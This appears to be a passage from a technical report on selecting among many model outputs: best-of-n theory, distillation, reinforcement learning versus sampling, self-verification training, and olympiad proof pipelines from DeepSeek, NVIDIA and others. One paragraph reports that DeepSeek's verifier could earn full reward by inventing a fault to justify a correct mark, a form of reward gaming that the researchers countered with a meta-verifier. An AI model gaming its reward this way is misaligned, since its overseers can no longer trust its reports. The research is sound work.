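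Gui and colleagues' training method, BoNBoN, uses the worst of the n answers as well as the best. One part fine-tunes the model on the best answer. The other adjusts how much training should favour the best answer over the worst. The right amount follows from the theory: best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability by n · u^(n−1), so the logarithms of the factors for the best and worst answers should differ on average by

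(n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)),

which is about 18 for n = 8. Using both answers extracts more information from the same samples. In their experiments, with a separate reward model as the judge, the method raised win rates substantially with little change in other properties of the text.

A student that perfectly imitated best-of-8 would need only one sample to match its 89% win rate against the original model, as measured by the judge. An imperfect student's win rate can be lower by at most √(D/2), where D is the KL divergence between the student and best-of-8, in either direction. If D is 0.02 nats, the loss is at most 10 percentage points, so the student would still win at least 79% of comparisons. If D is 0.5 nats, the loss could be as large as 50 points, which guarantees a win rate of only 39%.

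Even successful distillation has drawbacks compared with best-of-n. Best-of-n applies the judge to the actual answers to a new prompt, whereas the student has to generalise from its training prompts and nobody checks its answer. Distillation also fixes the value of n. If the judge wrongly ranks a correct answer at the tenth percentile, perfect distillation of best-of-16 makes that answer more than ten trillion times less likely, so a better judge could no longer find it among the student's samples.

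Selecting among the student's answers could in principle add to the gain. If the student perfectly reproduced the results of best-of-8 selection, picking the best of eight of its answers would be equivalent to best-of-64 selection from the original model. In practice, Nakano and colleagues gained little by combining training and selection, and Song and colleagues found that a model's own judgements stopped helping after a few rounds of training on them.

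### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

The idea of sharpening suggests that reinforcement learning may mostly make a model's existing good answers more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is right. Models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers beat their base models at small k, but the base models overtook them at large k. The researchers concluded that the training they studied had made the models better at reaching solutions the base models could already reach, but had not added new ones. They found that training on a stronger model's solutions could add new ones.

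Pass@k assumes a perfect selector, and an invented example shows how much this matters. Half of the problems are easy and half are hard. A base model solves the easy ones 50% of the time and the hard ones 5% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to 1%. The last two rows of the table assume that answers are resampled until a judge accepts one, with no limit on attempts. The ratio in each of these rows is the judge's probability of accepting a right answer divided by its probability of accepting a wrong one.

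| Measure | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 27.5% | 45.5% |
| Any of 100 samples right | 99.7% | 81.7% |
| Judge with a ratio of 9 | 61% | 54% |
| Judge with a ratio of 3 | 44% | 50% |

With the better judge, a user would still get better results by selecting from the base model, but the advantage would be seven percentage points instead of 18. The trained model gives better results with the weaker judge. A higher pass@k therefore shows that right answers are available, but a user benefits only if some judge can recognise them.

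Lucky guesses can also inflate pass@k. Sixteen random guesses at a multiple-choice question with four options will include the right one 99% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that base models often reach correct final answers through faulty reasoning. They counted a sample only if its final answer was correct and a language model judged its reasoning to be sound. By that measure, reinforcement learning kept an advantage at large k on difficult mathematics, though this conclusion depends on the judge's accuracy.

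Another reply is that earlier experiments stopped training too soon. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and report that it improved on some problems the base model failed however many samples it drew. Huang and colleagues' result on exploration makes this plausible, since reinforcement learning doesn't have to rely on answers from the original model. The evidence is consistent with short training mostly concentrating existing ability and longer, more varied training sometimes adding to it.

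Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, asked whether sampling alone could achieve what this training does. Their method samples from the base model's distribution raised to a power, which has the same form as the ideal result of sharpening by reinforcement learning. It starts with an answer, picks a random position, has the model rewrite everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version according to how probable each version is as a whole. The method therefore selects answers using the model's own probabilities, without prompting it to evaluate them.

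Raising the probabilities of whole answers to a power differs from lowering the temperature, which raises each token's probability to a power. In the earlier example with A and B, raising whole-answer probabilities to the fourth power produces the answer starting with B 84% of the time, whereas sampling at a temperature of 0.25, which applies the fourth power to each token, produces an answer starting with A 84% of the time.

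Karan and Du report results close to those of reinforcement learning on mathematics and science questions, and sometimes better on programming. Their samples also stayed more varied. The method generates several times as much text per query, so the economic argument for training still holds. But the results suggest that much of the measured gain from reinforcement learning could be obtained from the base model without a separate judge.

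### Training a model to judge itself

A developer can also use fine-tuning to make later selection work better. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* tested this on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. One version of each model learned to solve mathematics problems through reinforcement learning. A second learned only to judge its own solutions, which were labelled right or wrong using an answer key. The researchers balanced right and wrong solutions so that the model couldn't succeed by always giving the same verdict. A third version alternated between the two kinds of training.

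The table gives average single-sample accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Model size | Trained to solve | Trained to judge | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% |

Training a model to judge solutions gave about the same accuracy as training it to solve problems, and the solutions it wrote were much shorter. The 7-billion-parameter model used 1,152 tokens on average instead of 4,458, so a user could generate almost four of the shorter solutions with the tokens needed for one longer one. The researchers think the model learned to detect likely errors and stopped making checks that had no effect.

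The smallest model improved most at judging. Its accuracy in assessing another model's solutions rose from 45.6% to 62.3% after training to judge, but only to 46.0% after training to solve. At 7 billion parameters, accuracy was similar after both kinds of training, at 69.5% for training to judge and 68.8% for training to solve.

The researchers then combined the smallest model's verdicts with a majority vote. When the model had been trained to judge, adding its verdicts raised accuracy from 55.2% to 56.4% on MATH and from 25.8% to 27.2% on a set of olympiad problems. Verdicts from the original model and the one trained to solve problems made little difference or lowered accuracy. The gains are small, and the study covers only mathematics and small models, but the results show that fine-tuning and selection can complement each other when training improves the model's judgement as well as its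 answers.

### Planning for selection before pretraining

A developer who expects to draw many samples may also need to train a different model. Under Chinchilla scaling, a common rule for using a fixed training compute budget, a model is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) adds a budget for sampling. A model with N parameters needs about 6N operations per training token and 2N per generated token, so a developer can train a smaller model on more text and draw more samples from it with the same compute.

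The formulas were fitted to 106 models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters. The best choice was consistently a much smaller model trained for much longer. One comparison, on predicting the last word of a passage, gave two models the same training and sampling budgets. The model that followed the usual rule had 455 million parameters and could draw about two samples per problem, and at least one was correct on 27.3% of problems. The smaller model had 37 million parameters and was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter. It could draw 27 samples per problem, and at least one was correct on 49.9% of problems. Fine-tuning somewhat reduced the advantage of small models but didn't reverse it.

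These percentages are pass@k, so they again assume a perfect selector, and the sampling budget doesn't include checking the answers. Both favour small models. When a model judges its own answers, making it smaller also makes it a weaker judge, and Song and colleagues found that the smallest models usually gained nothing from self-selection. The recommendation is therefore safest for tasks with a reliable outside test that takes little compute, such as running a program. For self-selection, a developer would have to account for the judge's accuracy and compute use, which could favour a larger model.

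## Selection in released systems and competition entries

Several developers have published scores for systems that write many answers and choose among them. Most of these scores come from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students with six problems worth 7 points each. Contestants must write full proofs. A majority vote on final answers doesn't show which proofs are sound, so a system that drafts many proofs needs a judge to decide which to submit.

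### DeepSeekMath-V2

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that judges its own proofs. The same weights do the writing and the checking:

1. The model writes 64 proofs of a problem.
2. It checks each proof 64 times. Each check lists any faults and gives a mark of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, or 0 for a fatally flawed one.
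3. If a proof passes all 64 checks, the search stops.
4. Otherwise, the program takes the 64 proofs with the highest average marks and pairs each with eight of its checks, preferring those that found a fault.
5. The model writes a revised proof for each of the 512 pairs. The revisions join the pool, and the cycle repeats for up to 16 rounds.

Requiring a proof to pass all 64 checks can remove flawed proofs even when the model usually misses the flaw. If the checks are independent, a flawed proof that passes each check 90% of the time passes all 64 about once in 850 tries, but at 99% it passes them all more than half the time.

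With this search, the model solved five of the six problems at IMO 2025, for 83.3% of the points. It scored 73.8% on the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematical experts marked the highest-scoring proofs for the study.

All three contest scores come from the heavy search, so they don't show what a single proof would have earned. Shao and colleagues compared selected and unselected proofs on a different set, 31 problems from the IMO 2024 shortlist. The model made 32 separate attempts at each problem, revised each attempt up to seven times, and picked the proof it had marked highest. The chosen proofs scored significantly higher than the average attempt. However, DeepSeek's own verifier scored the proofs, and the model had learned to predict that verifier's marks, so a proof with a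 flaw that both missed would have counted as a success.

### How DeepSeek trained the judge

Before this training, the model was poor at judging its own proofs. When the researchers asked an earlier generator to write and assess a proof in one go, it tended to label the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

The researchers first trained the verifier by reinforcement learning on proofs that experts had marked. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its mark and the expert's. The verifier could earn the full reward by giving the right mark and inventing a fault to justify it, so the researchers trained a second judge, the meta-verifier, to decide whether the reported faults were real and justified the mark. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score raised the average quality of the verifier's checks, as rated by the meta-verifier, from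 0.85 to 0.96, while its marks stayed equally accurate.

The generator started from the verifier's weights. For a correctly formatted response, its reward was

0.76 · (verifier's mark for the proof) + 0.24 · (quality of the self-assessment),

where the second term depends on how close the model's own mark is to the verifier's and on whether the faults it reports are real. If a proof deserves 0, the model earns up to 0.24 for admitting this and nothing for claiming a perfect proof. A sound proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The model therefore gains by admitting errors, but gains more by correcting them.

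As the proofs improved, their remaining errors became harder for people to find. In the last two rounds of training, repeated checks by the verifier and meta-verifier replaced human labelling entirely. The researchers report that these automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

### The same loop without training

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a similar loop using only prompts. They tested it with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok-4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, each writing and judging its own solutions. The model drafts a solution, tries to improve it, and then lists critical errors and gaps in the argument. It can review this list and delete mistaken complaints before revising the solution. The program accepts a solution only if it passes all five checks, and can restart the procedure if no solution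 passes.

The loop solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems with each model. Huang and Yang present the full proofs as their main evidence. They report an accuracy of about 85.7%, which corresponds to 36 out of 42 points, although five complete solutions are worth only 35. Their first solutions to Problems 1 and 2 used hints suggesting induction and analytic geometry, respectively. Later runs solved both without hints but took more computation.

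For comparison, Huang and Yang cite a test by MathArena, an independent evaluation project. Each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and chose the most promising one, which people graded. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. These figures measure self-selection without the revision loop, but Huang and Yang cite no score for a random choice from the same 32 solutions. The difference between these scores and the full loop's 85.7% also can't be attributed to better selection alone, because the loop revises solutions and can restart.

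MathArena later ran Huang and Yang's public code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 competition for university students. The loop scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone. This is stronger evidence that the loop works, since outsiders ran the test, but the test doesn't separate the effects of selection, revision and extra computation.

### NVIDIA's entry in the 2026 olympiad

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system entered in the 2026 IMO. Official graders gave it 30 points, one above the threshold for a gold medal. The system used three versions of NVIDIA's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra: the general release, a version fine-tuned on examples of writing and checking proofs, and a version trained by reinforcement learning to write proofs. The judges were therefore the generator itself and other versions of the same model.

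In the first round, the three versions wrote 384 proofs per problem. The two specialised versions then checked each proof eight times, and the program accepted a proof only if it received full marks in all 16 checks. If none passed, the models revised the best candidates, for up to eight rounds in total. Finally, all three versions marked each finalist 16 times on the olympiad's scale from 0 to 7, and the program submitted the one with the highest average. The contest run used about 2.3 billion tokens and 4,800 GPU-hours.

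The system's own judges estimated its score at about 32 points, as did a jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 that marked the leading proofs after the contest. The whole overestimate came from Problems 3 and 6, where the official graders gave one point each. Moshkov and colleagues attribute the error to a blind spot shared by the models, so replacing the system's judges with this jury might not have helped.

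The researchers also used the jury to audit 300 proofs of practice problems and counted a proof as correct if the jury gave it full marks. The last column of the table shows the ratio t/f from the theory of faulty judges.

| Judge | Passes required | Right proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 8 of 8 | 77.2% | 31.6% | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement-trained | 8 of 8 | 35.8% | 12.4% | 2.9 |
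| Fine-tuned on examples | 8 of 8 | 30.9% | 4.5% | 6.9 |
| Both specialised versions | 16 of 16 | 18.7% | 1.1% | 17 |
| Both specialised versions | 12 of 16 | 69.1% | 25.4% | 2.7 |

Reinforcement learning on writing proofs mainly made the model a stricter judge. It accepted fewer proofs, whether correct or incorrect. The version that had also learned from examples of proof checking was much better at telling correct proofs from incorrect ones. The strictest panel rejected four out of five correct proofs, but rejected proofs stayed in the pool for revision, whereas accepting an incorrect proof could end the search.

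The ratio of 17 is uncertain because it depends on only two wrong proofs that the panel accepted. The jury gave one 6 points because of a minor formality. It gave the other 0 because the argument relied on a false symmetry and a counterexample disproved its conclusion. All three versions had given both proofs full marks in all eight of their checks, and the same models would probably have accepted them again in further checks.

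Another test kept the judge fixed and changed the candidates. With 128 first-round proofs per problem from the reinforcement-trained version, the top-ranked proofs scored 135 out of 210 on 30 practice problems. Doubling the number of proofs raised the score to 139. Instead adding 64 proofs from the version fine-tuned on examples raised it to 159, using about the same number of tokens. The fine-tuned version could solve problems that the reinforcement-trained one couldn't, so the judge had more correct proofs to choose from.

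### The missing comparison

None of these contest scores shows how much selection contributed. Suppose two systems each score 35 points by submitting perfect proofs of five problems and failing the sixth. In the first system, half of the candidate proofs of those five problems are right, so a random choice would score 17.5 points on average and selection added 17.5. In the second, 90% are right, so selection added only 3.5.

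Researchers could separate these cases by keeping the candidates fixed and having experts mark a random proof, the model's own choice and an outside judge's choice, without telling them which is which. For questions with short answers, they could also compare the answer chosen by majority vote. In systems that revise proofs, the judge also decides which candidates to develop further, so researchers would need to rerun the search with random scores in place of the judge's and the same amount of computation. A single olympiad is too small for such a test because one problem is worth a sixth of the points.

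The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of selection because it keeps the models fixed and changes the program around them. On the IMO 2026 problems, GLM 5.2 scored 20.7 points in its developer's own coding agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn's loop. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 2.0 points, and Claude Fable 5 solved every problem in both programs. A different frontier model audited each proof for grading, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. The comparison still changes the whole loop at once, so it can't show how much of the gain came from selection.

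*Magenta* (2026) relies less on a model's judgement. Its system writes a formal version of each proof in Lean, a language whose software checks every step. A final judge then looks for parts of the written solution that the formal proof leaves out. A solution counts as complete only if it passes both checks.

### Announcements with little detail

OpenAI and Google both announced scores of 35 points at IMO 2025. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs, while Google's result was officially certified. In the announcement as Willison quotes it on his weblog, OpenAI credits reinforcement learning and "test-time compute scaling" but doesn't explain how the system chose its proofs. Willison notes that Google used a single model within the time limit. A single model can write many proofs and choose among them, so this doesn't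 settle whether selection played a part.

In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each claimed a perfect score at that year's olympiad. Xiaohongshu said the organisers had graded its model's solutions, according to HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026). This news report does not describe either company's method.

Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (February 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on the GPQA science questions, using computation equivalent to 256 samples and a learned scoring model. The post describes the scorer as "a separate model", so this wasn't self-judgement, though the developers may have built the scorer from Claude. They also plotted the results of majority vote and the share of questions that at least one sample answered correctly, which are two of the comparisons that the olympiad results lack. They reported that the scorer kept improving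 accuracy beyond the limits of majority vote. This kind of sampling wasn't available to users of the deployed model.

Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, released later in 2025, scored higher than any human candidate on the company's engineering hiring test. VentureBeat reports that the system made several attempts and selected the best, but doesn't identify the judge. Without the test's two-hour limit, the model matched the best human candidate when using Anthropic's coding tool. Because the two results come from different conditions, comparing them doesn't show how much selection helped.

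Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 24, 2026) lists IMO 2026 and several multi-agent tests among its evaluations. Agents in a multi-agent test may divide a task instead of each attempting all of it, so a multi-agent score alone isn't evidence that a model can select its best answer.
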